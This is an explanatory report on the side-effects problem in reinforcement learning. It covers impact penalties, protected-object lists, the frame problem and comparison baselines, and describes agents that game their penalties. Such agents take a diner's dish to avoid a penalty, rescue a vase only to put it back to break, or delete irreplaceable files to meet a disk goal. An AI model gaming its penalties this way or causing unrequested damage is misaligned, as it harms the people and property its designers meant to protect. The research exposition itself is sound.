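# Avoiding side effects without naming the objects to protect

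## What a side effect is, and why the task reward is silent about it

Avoiding side effects is a research problem in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent, meaning any system that chooses actions, learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. In the standard example, a robot must carry a box across a room, and a vase stands on the shortest path. If the designer rewards the robot only for delivering the box, it will probably learn to walk through the vase.

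*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the usual statement of the problem. It argues that a reward concerning one aspect of a large environment amounts to indifference about every other aspect, so an agent that maximises it may do serious damage elsewhere for a very small gain in its task. A designer who foresees the broken vase can add a negative reward for it. But the robot could also short out electrical sockets or damage the walls in the same room, and it may not be feasible to find and penalise every such disruption in advance. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) recounts that researchers now raise the same concern about language-model agents, which act through software tools.

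### The vase in numbers

OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of an online introduction to reinforcement learning, defines most of the terms needed to describe the robot's choice exactly. A state is a complete description of the world at one moment. Here, it includes where the robot, the box and the vase are, and whether the vase is whole. In each state the agent takes an action, and its policy is the rule it uses to pick actions. After each action it receives a reward, a number that the designer's reward function computes. The agent's goal is to maximize the total of these rewards. Most formulations give later rewards less weight by multiplying a reward that arrives after $t$ steps by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1.

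The optimal value of a state is the total discounted reward an agent can expect from that state onwards if it acts optimally. The Q-value of an action in a state is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes that action first and acts optimally afterwards. An agent that knows its Q-values can act optimally by taking the action with the highest Q-value in every state. Work on side effects usually assumes that the agent also has a no-op, an action in which it does nothing for one step. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) give the no-op the same effect as switching the agent off for that step.

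Suppose that delivering the box earns a reward of 1, nothing else earns any reward, and the discount factor is 0.9. The path through the vase takes four steps, so the reward is delayed by three steps and is worth 0.9³ = 0.729 at the start. The way round takes six steps and is worth 0.9⁵ = 0.590. These are the Q-values of the first step in each direction, so the robot goes straight ahead. After one idle step, the best policy is still the path through the vase, so the no-op has a Q-value of 0.9⁴ = 0.656, which is also higher than the value of going round.

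Both routes earn the same reward, but the shorter one earns it sooner. The calculation doesn't include the condition of the vase. Raising the delivery reward to 100 doesn't change which route is better, since the shorter one is then worth 72.9 and the longer one 59.0. With a reward of 1 and no discounting, both routes are worth 1, so an optimal policy may take either, and the vase survives only by luck. Designers often add a small penalty for each step to make the agent finish quickly, which makes the shorter route optimal even though it breaks the vase.

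### Side effects and protected objects

In this report, a side effect is a change the agent causes that its task did not require. The broken vase is a side effect because the robot could have delivered the box without breaking it, but the box's new position is not, because delivering the box required moving it. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) likewise describes side effects as unnecessary changes to the environment. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) includes the user's wishes in its definition, counting changes to features of the environment that the user does not expect or want to change. Leaving those wishes out has the advantage of separating whether a task required a change from whether anyone minds it. Footprints in the dust are a side effect of crossing the room, at least if a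 cleaner route existed, but few people would object to them.

The vase is also a protected object, meaning something that the designer wants left intact and the evaluator scores, but that the agent's reward does not include. The task reward is the reward function the designer actually wrote, while the true objective is the one that would express everything the designer wants, including what to leave alone.

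*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) divides a reward into a part for the task and a part for how the agent should treat its environment whatever the task is. Designers find the task part relatively easy, since they built the agent for that task and have thought about it. They are more likely to make mistakes in the environment part, which has to cover everything else that could happen. Several of these papers compare the difficulty to the frame problem, which McCarthy and Hayes raised in 1969 for older, logic-based AI. The frame problem is how to state everything that an action does not change. Avoiding side effects this way would require an equally long list of everything that an action *should* not change.

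### Scoring damage the agent cannot see

To test whether an agent spares an object that its reward does not cover, an experimenter needs to record damage without showing the record to the agent. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) does this in a series of small test worlds, each a grid of at most ten by ten cells. Each world has a reward function, which the agent observes and learns from, and a performance function, which is hidden from the agent and measures what the designers really wanted.

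"AI Safety Gridworlds" includes a side-effects world in which a box stands between the agent and a goal cell. The agent pushes the box one cell by walking into it. On the shortest path, it pushes the box down into a corner and can't get it out again. On a slightly longer path, it pushes the box to the right and can push it back later. The visible reward is 50 for reaching the goal and −1 for every step. The hidden score also subtracts 5 if the box ends up against a continuous wall, or 10 if it ends up in a corner. Under the hidden score, keeping the box out of the corner is worth a detour of up to nine extra steps, but the visible reward is always highest on the shortest path.

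Leike and colleagues trained two then-recent learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps each. Both learned to collect high reward in this world, regardless of whether the box could still be moved back. This did not surprise the researchers, because neither algorithm has a mechanism for avoiding side effects.

Leike and colleagues consider the objection that it is unfair to judge an agent by a score it cannot observe. They reply that designers outside the laboratory also give agents incomplete rewards and then live with the consequences. They add that an agent could still do well, for example through a general preference for reversible actions or through advice from people. An agent that learned from the hidden score would not show that it can avoid side effects its reward leaves out. The results also depend on how the experimenter weighs damage against failure. *Conservative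 Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) reused the box world with a visible reward of 1 for the goal and a hidden penalty of −2 for the side effect. This scale ranks an idle agent quite differently from the one Leike and colleagues used.

| Outcome in the box world | Score in Leike and colleagues | Score in Turner and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Agent reaches the goal and the box stays recoverable | 50 minus the number of steps | 1 |
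| Agent reaches the goal and the box is stuck in a corner | 40 minus the number of steps | −1 |
| Agent never reaches the goal and leaves the box alone | −100 | 0 |

The −100 comes from a penalty of 1 per step over an episode's maximum of 100 steps. On the first scale, an agent that does nothing scores far below one that jams the box into the corner on its way to the goal, but on the second it scores higher. A method that makes agents timid will therefore look better in experiments that use the second scale, and an average score means little without a count of how often the agent finished its task.

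### After training, not during it

A robot can also break a vase while it is still learning, because it has to try moves whose results it does not yet know. Researchers treat such accidents as a separate problem, called safe exploration. This report is about side effects that a trained agent has reason to cause. To identify them, Lindner and colleagues imagine an oracle that supplies the best possible policy for the reward as written, and ask which side effects would still occur. The robot with the box would still break the vase under that policy, and more practice would make it do so more reliably.

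This is also why the fault does not correct itself. An agent that falls into a pit loses reward, so it has an incentive to learn to avoid pits, but it loses no reward for causing a side effect that its reward function leaves out.

The experiments follow the same division. Turner and colleagues let their learning agent move at random for the first 4,000 of its 6,000 episodes and evaluated only its final policy, so damage it did during training did not count. This is reasonable in a simulation, where every episode starts with a fresh room. Training a physical robot in a furnished house would also require a method for safe exploration.

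### The general form of the remedy

Most proposals leave the task reward as it is and subtract a penalty for changing the environment. In the notation of Krakovna and colleagues, the agent receives at every step

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \cdot d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1})$$

where $r$ is the task reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, and $s_{t+1}$ is the state that results. The baseline $s'_{t+1}$ is the state that serves for comparison. It is often the state in which the world would be if the agent had taken no action, as *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes in its summary of this literature, though other choices exist and the choice has large consequences. The deviation measure $d$ turns the difference between the two states into a number. The penalty strength $\beta$ sets how much that number weighs against the task. A formula of this kind, which scores how much the agent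 has changed its environment, is an impact measure.

The penalty must not stop the agent from doing its job, and some jobs involve destruction. Krakovna and colleagues use the example of an agent that has to break eggs to make an omelette. Breaking an egg is as irreversible as breaking a vase, so a strict rule against irreversible change would forbid the omelette however much the designer wanted it. A penalty is more flexible because the reward for the task can outweigh it.

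Suppose that breaking the vase and breaking the eggs each count as a deviation of 1, that the penalty applies once, on the agent's second step, and that no other change counts. With a penalty strength of 0.5, the discounted penalty is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. This lowers the value of the path through the vase from the earlier 0.729 to 0.279, so the way round, still worth 0.590, becomes the better route. If the omelette also earns a reward of 1 on the fourth step, it too is worth 0.279 after the penalty. The only alternative is no omelette, which is worth 0, so the agent breaks the eggs. The formula does not distinguish intended from unintended changes. The agent treats the two cases differently only because it can avoid the vase with little loss of reward but cannot make the omelette without breaking the eggs.

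Much therefore depends on the penalty strength. In this example, any value between about 0.16 and 0.80 gives the right behaviour in both cases. At 0.1 the robot breaks the vase again, and at 1 the cook does nothing. The penalty also never amounts to a prohibition. At a strength of 0.5, the robot would still break the vase if the detour took fourteen steps, because the detour would then be worth only 0.254.

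Krakovna and colleagues tried eight penalty strengths from 0.1 to 300 for each penalty in each test world, and kept the one that gave the best score on a hidden performance measure. The agent never saw this score, but the researchers used it to set the penalty strength in the agent's reward. Someone designing an agent for an ordinary room has no such score, so these results show what a well-chosen strength can achieve but not how to find it.

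The deviation measure also has to account for the size of a change. Krakovna and colleagues point out in the 2020 paper that a measure which records only whether the agent can undo its changes would give breaking an egg and setting the kitchen on fire the same score. Once the agent had broken an egg to make the omelette, it would have no further reason to be careful.

The calculation above also took the shortcut of assigning the broken vase a deviation of 1 by hand. A designer who could do that for every object would not need an impact measure. In the actual proposals, the penalty compares two states by some general property, such as what the agent could still achieve from each of them. It contains no term for the vase, yet the agent may learn to walk round it. Turner and colleagues report that agents in their small test worlds avoid side effects although nobody has specified what counts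 as one. The central question for the rest of the subject is how such a penalty can protect the vase.

Amodei and colleagues give two reasons to think an agent might avoid side effects without a list of objects to protect. First, side effects are similar across very different tasks. A painting robot and a cleaning robot, for example, should both avoid knocking over the furniture. Second, they expect side effects to be bad on average, because people have already arranged their surroundings more or less as they like them, so a disturbance is more likely to make things worse than better. On this view, a penalty on change is a rough substitute for the part of the reward that the designer could not write. It is only rough because people welcome some changes, and because somebody still has to decide what counts as a change. A spinning fan, for example, is either a constant feature of a room or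 a source of endless change, depending on how a program represents the room.

Amodei and colleagues also proposed a simple experiment in which an agent is given an easy goal, such as moving a block, in a room full of vases. The experimenter rearranges the vases at random in every episode so that the agent cannot memorise a safe path, then checks whether it learns to avoid them without being told to.

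## Listing what must not be touched

The most direct way to protect the vase is to name it. A designer can forbid the robot to touch the vase or penalize the robot if it does. The designer can also list everything the robot may change and leave the vase off the list. Researchers have used such rules for decades, and they work well in some settings.

### Rules for a software agent

In *The First Law of Robotics* (1994), Weld and Etzioni wrote such rules for planners, programs that take a goal and a description of the available actions and search for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. In one of their examples, a user tells a software agent to bring disk use below 90%. The agent does so by deleting irreplaceable LaTeX files, the source texts of typeset documents, without first copying them to tape. The goal concerned only disk space, so it did not rule out deleting the files.

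Their remedy is a constraint with the name *dont-disturb*. It takes a logical sentence $C$, such as "$f$ is on tape or $f$ is a file", where $f$ stands for any item. A plan satisfies the constraint if no action makes $C$ false for an item for which it was true at the start:

$$\text{if } W_0 \models C\theta \text{ then } W_j \models C\theta, \quad \text{for every } j \text{ from } 1 \text{ to } n$$

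Here $W_0$ describes the world before the plan begins and $W_j$ describes it after the $j$-th of $n$ actions. The symbol $\theta$ stands for any assignment of particular items to the variables, and $\models$ means that the sentence on the right follows from the description on the left. The agent does not have to repair violations that already existed. For example, if a person's files must stay private and one is already public, the agent can leave that one public but must not expose any others.

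Whenever the planner considers adding an action, it checks each of the action's effects against each constraint. Deleting paper.tex conflicts with the constraint above if the file is not on tape. The planner can ignore a conflict if the effect was already true at the start, for instance because the file was missing. If the action does harm only under some condition, the planner can make sure the condition doesn't hold. It can also satisfy the constraint in another way, or drop the action and look for a different one. Here the file exists and deletion always removes it, so the planner has to copy it to tape first or leave it alone. If deleting valuable files is the only way to free the space, the agent should refuse the request.

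A weaker constraint, *restore*, only requires $C$ to be true again when the plan ends. An agent that searches old mail may uncompress the mail files as long as it compresses them again afterwards. Unlike *dont-disturb*, which overrides the user's goal, *restore* gives way to it. The planner therefore finds a safe plan for the goal first and then adds clean-up steps, giving up on any that it cannot achieve. This can leave avoidable mess, because if two actions would reach the goal and the planner picks the one whose mess it cannot remove, it doesn't go back and try the other. Weld and Etzioni did not run into this problem in the cases they investigated, partly, they say, because most actions on a computer or in a kitchen are reversible.

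They also discuss the omelette, and ask how many eggs the agent should be allowed to break. They suggest a further constraint to minimize the use of valuable resources, but an agent might have to examine every possible plan to find the most economical one.

### Charging for contact

In reinforcement learning, the simplest rule of this kind is a contact penalty, a negative reward for touching a named object or entering its location. In the room with the vase, a contact penalty of 1 on the second step lowers the value of the direct path by 0.9, from 0.729 to −0.171. The way round is still worth 0.590, so it is now the better path. Unlike a general penalty on change of the same strength, the contact penalty doesn't affect the cook, because the eggs are not on the list.

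The designer still has to scale the penalty to the task reward. If the delivery earns 100, a penalty of 1 no longer changes the robot's choice. The penalty would have to exceed about 15.4.

Researchers often avoid this problem by recording damage as a cost, separate from the reward. *Constrained Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Robust Cross-Entropy Method* (2020) does this in Safety Gym, a set of simulated test environments from OpenAI. A robot has to complete a task among vases, which move when touched, and hazards, which are areas it should not enter. Each step has a cost of 1 if the robot touches a vase or enters a hazard, and 0 otherwise.

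The agent then faces a constrained Markov decision process. A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical model of states, actions and rewards, and the constrained version adds a cost $c$ and a limit $d$:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t, a_t)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t c(s_t, a_t)\right] \le d$$

The agent looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected reward among those whose expected total cost stays within the limit. A large enough reward can outweigh a penalty, but it cannot justify exceeding the limit. However, a limit above zero permits some contact. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses a limit of 20 in Safety Gym, so an agent could spend 20 steps touching vases and still comply. Two standard methods for constrained problems exceeded even that limit, both during training and after their behaviour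 had settled.

A limit of zero makes the constraint hard, meaning that the agent may never violate it. *SB-TRPO* (2025) sets the limit to zero for every constrained method it compares. Learning under hard constraints can be difficult. *HASARD* (2025) tested them in simulated environments that the agent sees through a camera. In one of these, any contact with lava ended the episode. Two learning methods that account for costs became so cautious that they earned almost no reward. Similarly, a delivery robot that learned not to move would avoid breaking a vase but would fail to deliver its box.

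### Listing what may change

A designer can instead list what the agent may change and forbid changes to everything else. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) describes the world by a set of features, such as the position of each box and the cleanliness of each carpet. The paper sorts these features into free ones, which the agent may change, locked ones, which it may not, and unknown ones, which nobody has told it about. The agent treats unknown features as locked.

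They find the best permitted policy by linear programming, a method for maximising a sum under linear constraints. The variables are numbers $x(s,a)$, each of which gives the expected discounted number of times that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. The program maximises the total reward while requiring

$$x(s,a) = 0$$

for every action in every state where a locked or unknown feature differs from its initial value. Any policy that the program returns therefore never enters such a state. The guarantee depends on the agent having a complete and correct model of how its actions change the features.

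This rule forbids even temporary changes. If whether a door is open is a locked feature, a robot that opens the door breaks the rule even if it closes the door behind itself. Zhang and colleagues therefore also consider revertible features, which the agent may change as long as it changes them back by the end. Locked and revertible features differ in much the same way as *dont-disturb* and *restore*.

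### Gaps in the list

The most obvious weakness of any list is that it may be incomplete. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a housekeeping robot that leaves doors open to save time and lets the cat escape. The owner may have told the robot not to knock over a priceless vase but never thought to mention the cat. Krakovna and colleagues note that designers usually patch the reward function after they see something go wrong, which does not help with damage they neither foresaw nor observed. The patch also comes too late if the damage they observed is irreversible.

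An object missing from a list of prohibitions has no protection, while a list of permissions that omits a change may prevent the agent from doing its job. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a robot has to switch something off in another room. The quickest route dirties a carpet. The three alternatives they draw all require opening a door, and two also require moving a box first. The robot can't use any of the four routes until the user permits at least one of these changes. Zhang and colleagues let it ask the user about a few unknown features, since asking about all of them would be tedious.

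A list of permitted effects is harder to complete when a task has wide consequences. In a LessWrong forum discussion under the heading *worrying about the vase whitelisting*, one commenter considers an agent that cures cancer. The list would have to permit the important long-term results of success, such as longer lives, and the commenter thinks it would be hard to include them all.

### Features the agent cannot represent

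A list can also name the right thing and still fail because the agent cannot represent it. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022) describes an agent that dirties a rug by pushing a box over it, because its model leaves out this effect. Adding "keep the rug clean" to the list would not help, because the model predicts that the rug stays clean on every route. Zhang and colleagues' guarantee would not help either, since it covers only the features in the model.

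According to Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2022), in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, people usually design hand-built planning models for specific tasks, often without the symbols needed to represent many side effects. A model for delivering boxes needs the positions of the boxes and the robot, but not the state of the carpet. Better cameras and models learned from data would reduce this problem, though some changes are hard to see, such as a strong magnet wiping a hard drive.

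### Exceptions

Even if the list is complete and the agent can represent everything on it, many entries will need exceptions. In the box world of Leike and colleagues, the box blocks the way, so a rule against moving it would make the task impossible. A rule that permits moving it would let the agent wedge it into a corner. The designers wanted neither, so the correct entry is that the agent may move the box, but only to a place from which it can move it back. Which places qualify depends on where the walls are and, in a room with several boxes, on where the other boxes are, because one box can trap another.

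Exceptions like these involve more than one feature. Zhang and colleagues mention a user who lets the robot leave interior doors open as long as the exterior doors stay closed. The robot cannot decide whether the kitchen door may be open without considering the front door.

The number of possible exceptions grows much faster than the number of objects. If a designer records five properties of each object in a room of 20, such as its position and whether it is clean, intact, open and switched on, the room has 100 features. The designer could feasibly write a rule for each feature, but there are also 4,950 pairs of features and 161,700 groups of three, each of which could need an exception. If every feature has only two values, the room has $2^{100}$ possible states, which is more than $10^{30}$. Zhang and colleagues say that the number of combinations their method has to consider could, in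 the worst case, be as large as the number of states.

These figures are upper limits. Most pairs need no exception, since whether the window is clean hardly affects the lamp, but someone still has to check the pairs to find the ones that matter. General rules also reduce the work considerably. Weld and Etzioni's sentence about tape covers every file on the disk, however many there are. Zhang and colleagues suggest treating all boxes alike when the user's answer would be the same for each, or requiring the robot to close every door by the end even where it could sometimes leave one open. The second simplification loses some efficiency but is still safe.

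### Contact is not damage

A list may also describe the wrong event. Contact penalties are popular in simulations partly because a program can easily detect when two objects touch. But the designer wants to prevent damage, and contact and damage can each happen without the other.

In *IMPACT*, Ling, Owalekar and colleagues (2025) study a robot arm that has to reach an object in a crowded space, where some contact may be unavoidable. Brushing against a soft pillow, they note, is different from toppling a glass vase. Their system gives an image of the scene to GPT-4o, a model that accepts pictures and text, and asks it to rate how poorly each object tolerates contact, from 0 to 10. In one scene, a toy bear got a 3 and a wine glass an 8. The system then estimates what would happen if the arm pushed each low-rated object from various directions, because a push that is harmless to the bear might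 knock it into the glass.

Ling and colleagues compared their full system with planners that avoid all contact, in 20 simulated scenes. A trial succeeded only if the arm reached its target and stayed within limits on contact and on how far it moved fragile objects. The full system succeeded in 73.75% of trials, and the planners that avoided contact succeeded in 15.00 to 28.75%. The most direct comparison is between two versions that used the same search method. The version that avoided contact reached the target in 23.33% of trials and moved fragile objects by 1.93 cm, while the version that allowed some contact reached it in 78.00% and moved them by 2.51 cm. The strict rule thus protected fragile objects slightly better, but the arm usually failed to reach its target. They designed the scenes to test movement with contact, so the difference would be smaller in a tidy room.

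How hard a robot pushes matters as well as what it touches. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Tactile-based Interactive Motion Planner for Robots in Unknown Cluttered Environments*, built a robot with a touch-sensitive skin that feels its way past obstacles. Its first contact with an object had a force of about 1 newton, roughly the weight of a small apple. In a cabinet with no contact-free path, the robot gained 37.5% more space to move by gently pushing objects, and finished exploring.

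A contact cost cannot reflect how much damage the contact does. Under the Safety Gym rule, a robot incurs a cost of 10 for leaning lightly against a vase for ten steps but only 1 for knocking it over with a single blow, so an agent that keeps its cost low would knock the vase over rather than lean on it.

An agent can also damage an object without touching it. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that opens the door of a house and leaves for a store, after which the wind blows in and knocks over a vase. They use the example to compare baselines, but it is also a problem for a contact penalty, which stays at zero because the agent never goes near the vase.

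Weld and Etzioni's constraint seems better suited to this case, because it can protect a condition, such as "the vase is intact", no matter how the vase might break. But their planner checks only the effects that its model lists for each action, and Weld and Etzioni assume that the agent is the only cause of change. The model therefore contains no wind, and the only effect of opening the door is that the door is open, so the plan passes the check.

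Even a rule that protects a condition can specify the wrong condition. The constraint on the LaTeX files requires each item to be on tape or to exist as a file. An agent could free disk space by deleting all the text in paper.tex and keeping the empty file. This would satisfy the constraint, but the user would still lose the paper.

The designer could penalize the robot for a broken vase instead of a touched one. This would be an improvement, but the designer would have to define damage for every kind of object and give the robot a way to detect it. A vase breaks, a rug gets dirty, and a file can lose its contents while keeping its name. If the penalty applies no matter who breaks the vase, the robot also has a reason to protect it from the children.

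### The frame problem

McCarthy and Hayes ran into the frame problem when they tried to prove, in formal logic, that someone with a telephone and a directory could call another person by looking up the number and dialing it. The proof failed because the premises didn't establish that the caller still had the telephone after looking up the number, so they had to add that as a separate premise. They observed that a world with $n$ actions and $m$ changeable facts might need $m \times n$ such statements. With 20 actions and 100 facts, that could require 2,000 statements, nearly all saying that a particular action does not change a particular fact.

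*The Frame Problem in Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy* describes this as an obstacle that early attempts to formalise common sense soon ran into, and distinguishes it from the philosophical problem of the same name. Planning languages avoid the long list by specifying only the facts that each action makes true and those it makes false. The planner assumes by default that everything else stays the same, which Klassen and colleagues call the frame assumption.

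With this assumption, a planner can work out a plan's side effects itself. Klassen and colleagues compare the facts before and after the plan and count every change that the goal did not ask for. They consider choosing the plan with the fewest such changes. As they point out, this count does not distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones. For example, moving a cup and breaking a vase could each count as one change.

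The frame problem is how to represent what an action leaves unchanged, while the side-effects problem is how to decide which changes to allow. Krakovna and colleagues are right that both require someone to consider every aspect of the environment, but solving the frame problem does not solve the side-effects problem. Even if a robot's model correctly predicts that the straight path will break the vase, the robot will take that path if its reward depends only on the box.

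The default also works less well for side effects. "Nothing else changes" is usually true of a simple action, so a planner loses little by assuming it. The corresponding rule for side effects would be "nothing else may change", and Zhang and colleagues treat unknown features this way. But this rule is often stricter than what people want, since most would not mind if the robot moved a chair on its way across the room.

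### Where a list is enough

All these failures are less serious in a closed, well-understood setting. A robot in a fenced factory cell handles the same few parts every day, and nobody brings in new objects unexpectedly. Its designers can know every object in the cell and test the robot's model against each one. They may well be able to write a complete list, and would then have little reason to replace it with a general impact measure that is harder to predict.

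An explicit list has two advantages over such a measure. Someone who reads the list can notice that the vase is missing, and a program can quickly check a plan against it. In Weld and Etzioni's method, the time for each check grows with the number of effects the action has times the length of the constraint, so an action with four effects and a constraint with two terms need about eight comparisons. Finding a plan that avoids the forbidden effects may still take longer.

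Their *dont-disturb* constraints also never contradict each other. Each one forbids only new violations, so an agent can always satisfy the whole set by doing nothing, which causes none. With ordinary rules, which require a condition to be true over some period, no general procedure can decide whether a set is consistent.

Some rules also restrict behavior that may leave no lasting change. *CRAX* (2026), a set of test environments, has five kinds of constraint, which cover collisions and hazardous areas, speed, height, contact between certain limbs and the ground, and leaving a permitted region. In *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), simulated robots earn more reward for running faster but incur a cost on every step above a speed limit. A robot that races past a person and stops may leave the room unchanged, so comparing the room before and after would not reveal the danger, but a speed limit addresses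 it directly. Explicit limits are also useful for today's software agents, whose operators can list the files or accounts the agents may touch.

A list is enough only under quite demanding conditions, though. Weld and Etzioni assume that the agent has complete and correct information about the initial state, that nothing else changes the world, and that every action has predictable effects. They call relaxing the first two assumptions the most important question their work leaves open. None of the three assumptions holds in a family home. Someone who puts a robot there can still forbid it to touch the stove, since the stove is a known danger in a known place, but would need another way to protect whatever the family brings home next week.

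## Penalising change: the choice of comparison state

A designer who cannot list everything worth protecting can penalise change itself. The simplest impact measure describes the world by a set of features, such as where each object is and whether it is intact. It then counts how many of them differ from their values when the agent started:

$$d(s_t; s_0) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\left[\phi_i(s_t) \neq \phi_i(s_0)\right]$$

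Here $\phi_i(s)$ is the value of the $i$-th feature in state $s$, and each term is 1 if the feature has changed and 0 otherwise. This state-difference penalty gives the delivery robot a reason to walk round the vase, even though nobody named the vase as an object to protect, because breaking it changes a feature and so increases the penalty.

The count doesn't measure how serious a difference is. Sliding a box across the floor changes its position and crushing it in place changes its condition, but each change counts as 1. In the box world of Leike and colleagues, the box ends up in a new cell whether the agent pushes it somewhere it can be moved back from or jams it into a corner. The safe route takes longer and keeps the agent away from its starting cell for more steps, so the penalty is, if anything, lower for pushing the box into the corner.

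A more detailed description changes the counts but doesn't make them track harm. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) describes an extreme case in which an AI finds that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth, which will noticeably shift the orbits of the planets within a billion years. If the measure adds up displaced mass, killing every human would count as trivial by comparison.

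### A world without the agent

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, face the same difficulty in a more general form. Physically, everything an AI does or fails to do rearranges particles, and the differences grow with time. They therefore look for a measure of *important* change, and compare the actual world with one in which nobody ever managed to switch the AI on. To give that second world a definite probability, they imagine that the switching-on signal passes through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. The AI then maximises

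$$U = u - \mu R$$

where $u$ measures success at the task, $R$ is the impact and $\mu$ is the penalty strength. They put an upper limit on $u$, so that success at the task can never outweigh an unlimited amount of impact.

One of their definitions of $R$ uses millions or even billions of broad, unrelated variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. If $V_w$ is the list of values that these variables take in world $w$, and $X$ is the event that the signal gets through, then

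$$R = \max_w \left| P(V_w \mid X) - P(V_w \mid \neg X) \right|$$

Because the formula compares probabilities, consequences that nobody could predict hardly count. Armstrong and Levinstein describe an AI that makes breakfast for a fickle voter on the day of a very close election. Choosing apricots over biscuits may decide the result, but so could countless other small things, and the AI could not have foreseen it. But an AI taking over the world would disturb some of the variables in predictable ways. The measure is a safeguard against catastrophe, and a broken vase would barely affect any of these variables.

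A penalty on all impact also prevents useful work. Suppose an asteroid is heading for Earth and someone asks a low-impact AI to aim a laser at it. Deflecting the asteroid would make the world very different from one without the AI, so the AI won't do it. Armstrong and Levinstein avoid this problem by changing the comparison. They use two AIs. Each computes one of the laser's two coordinates and considers only the worlds in which the other AI is off. In those worlds the laser misses, so giving the correct coordinate has little impact. Both AIs therefore give their correct coordinates, and the laser hits the asteroid. The arrangement fails if either AI can observe that the other is running.

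They also doubt that a designer could safely find the penalty strength by starting high and lowering it until the AI does something useful. The range of safe and useful values may be very narrow, so a single step could take the AI from doing nothing to doing something dangerous.

### Three baselines

Most later work compares single states instead of whole distributions, and uses an agent that takes the no-op as the reference instead of one that was never switched on. These references differ slightly because, as Lindner and colleagues note, the mere presence of an idle agent can influence its surroundings. Researchers have mainly considered three baselines.

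| Baseline | State for comparison at step $t$ | Symbol |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The state in which the agent began | $s_0$ |
| Inaction | The state the world would be in if the agent had taken the no-op at every step since the start | $s_t^{(0)}$ |
| Stepwise inaction | The state the world would be in if the agent had acted as it did until step $t-1$ and then taken the no-op in place of its last action | $s_t^{(t-1)}$ |

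The number in brackets is the step from which the agent does nothing. If only the agent can change the room, the starting state and the inaction baseline are identical, because an idle agent leaves everything as it was. They differ as soon as something else in the room moves.

### Taking food from a diner

Krakovna and colleagues use a small simulated sushi restaurant to show the problem with using the starting state for comparison. After each of the agent's actions, a conveyor belt carries a dish one cell to the right, and a hungry person eats it if it reaches the end. The agent earns a reward for reaching a goal cell, which takes the same number of steps whether or not it knocks the dish off the belt on the way.

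If the baseline is the starting state, the person eating their meal can count as damage. The meal existed at the start, and once it has been eaten, the agent can't return to any state that contains it. If the deviation measure penalises such losses, the agent can lower its penalty by taking the meal away. This is interference: stopping a process the agent did not start, only to lower its own penalty. Turner and colleagues point out that the same baseline can penalise the movement of a clock's hands.

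Krakovna and colleagues (2020) turn this idea into a formal test. They set the task reward to zero, so the agent receives only the reward or penalty for its impact. If any policy then earns more reward than the default policy of doing nothing, the agent has an incentive to interfere. With the starting-state penalty, an agent without a task would still do better by grabbing the dish than by standing still.

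The inaction baseline removes this incentive. The person would have eaten the dish even if the agent had done nothing, so the dish is missing from both states and the meal adds nothing to the penalty.

### Rescuing a vase and then breaking it

In a second conveyor belt world, the belt carries a vase that will break if it reaches the end, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. The designer wants the agent to rescue the vase and then stay put. But the vase breaks under the inaction baseline, so the agent receives a penalty for as long as the real vase is whole. The agent can avoid further penalty by collecting the reward, then putting the vase back on the belt and letting it break. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting.

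Suppose the agent gets a reward of 50 for rescuing the vase, which would otherwise break on step 4 of a 20-step episode, and a penalty of 1 for every step on which its vase is whole and the baseline's vase is broken. If it keeps the vase, it is penalised on 17 steps and scores 33. If it puts the vase back, so that it breaks on step 6, it is penalised on only two steps and scores 48. Changing the size of the penalty doesn't help. With a penalty of 0.1 per step, the scores are 48.3 and 49.8, so breaking the vase is still better. With a penalty above about 2.9, keeping the vase scores lower than never rescuing it.

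The stepwise inaction baseline, which Turner and colleagues introduced, prevents this. When the agent takes the vase off the belt, it receives a penalty of 1 for the difference between acting and not acting. From then on, the rescued vase is part of the baseline, so leaving it alone adds no penalty and the agent ends with 49. Putting the vase back would incur another penalty. Under this baseline, doing nothing is never penalised.

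### How the penalties scored

Krakovna and colleagues tested each baseline with three deviation measures. Unreachability is how hard it is to get from the current state to the baseline state. Relative reachability averages how much harder each possible state has become to reach, and the attainable-utility measure compares how much reward the agent could still earn on other goals. Discounted versions count the steps needed to reach a state, while undiscounted ones count only whether the agent can ever reach it. For relative reachability and attainable utility, the researchers also compared "truncated" versions, which penalise only losses, with "absolute" versions, which penalise gains as well.

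The agents used tabular Q-learning, which stores a separate value estimate for every action in every state. They trained for 10,000 episodes, and the share of random actions fell from 1 to 0 over the first 9,000, then stayed there. A perfect model of each world supplied the outcomes of the no-op. Krakovna and colleagues averaged the results over 20 runs and rescaled the hidden performance score so that 1 represents the best possible behaviour and 0 represents the fault being tested.

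| Baseline | Sushi belt | Vase belt |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.8 | 0.98 |
| Starting state | 0 for relative reachability and attainable utility; unreachability does not cause interference | Good with every measure |
| Inaction | Close to 1 with every measure | 0 for discounted unreachability and discounted relative reachability; every absolute version causes offsetting; undiscounted unreachability and undiscounted, truncated relative reachability do not; discounted, truncated attainable utility is mixed |
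| Stepwise inaction | Close to 1 with every measure | Good with every measure |

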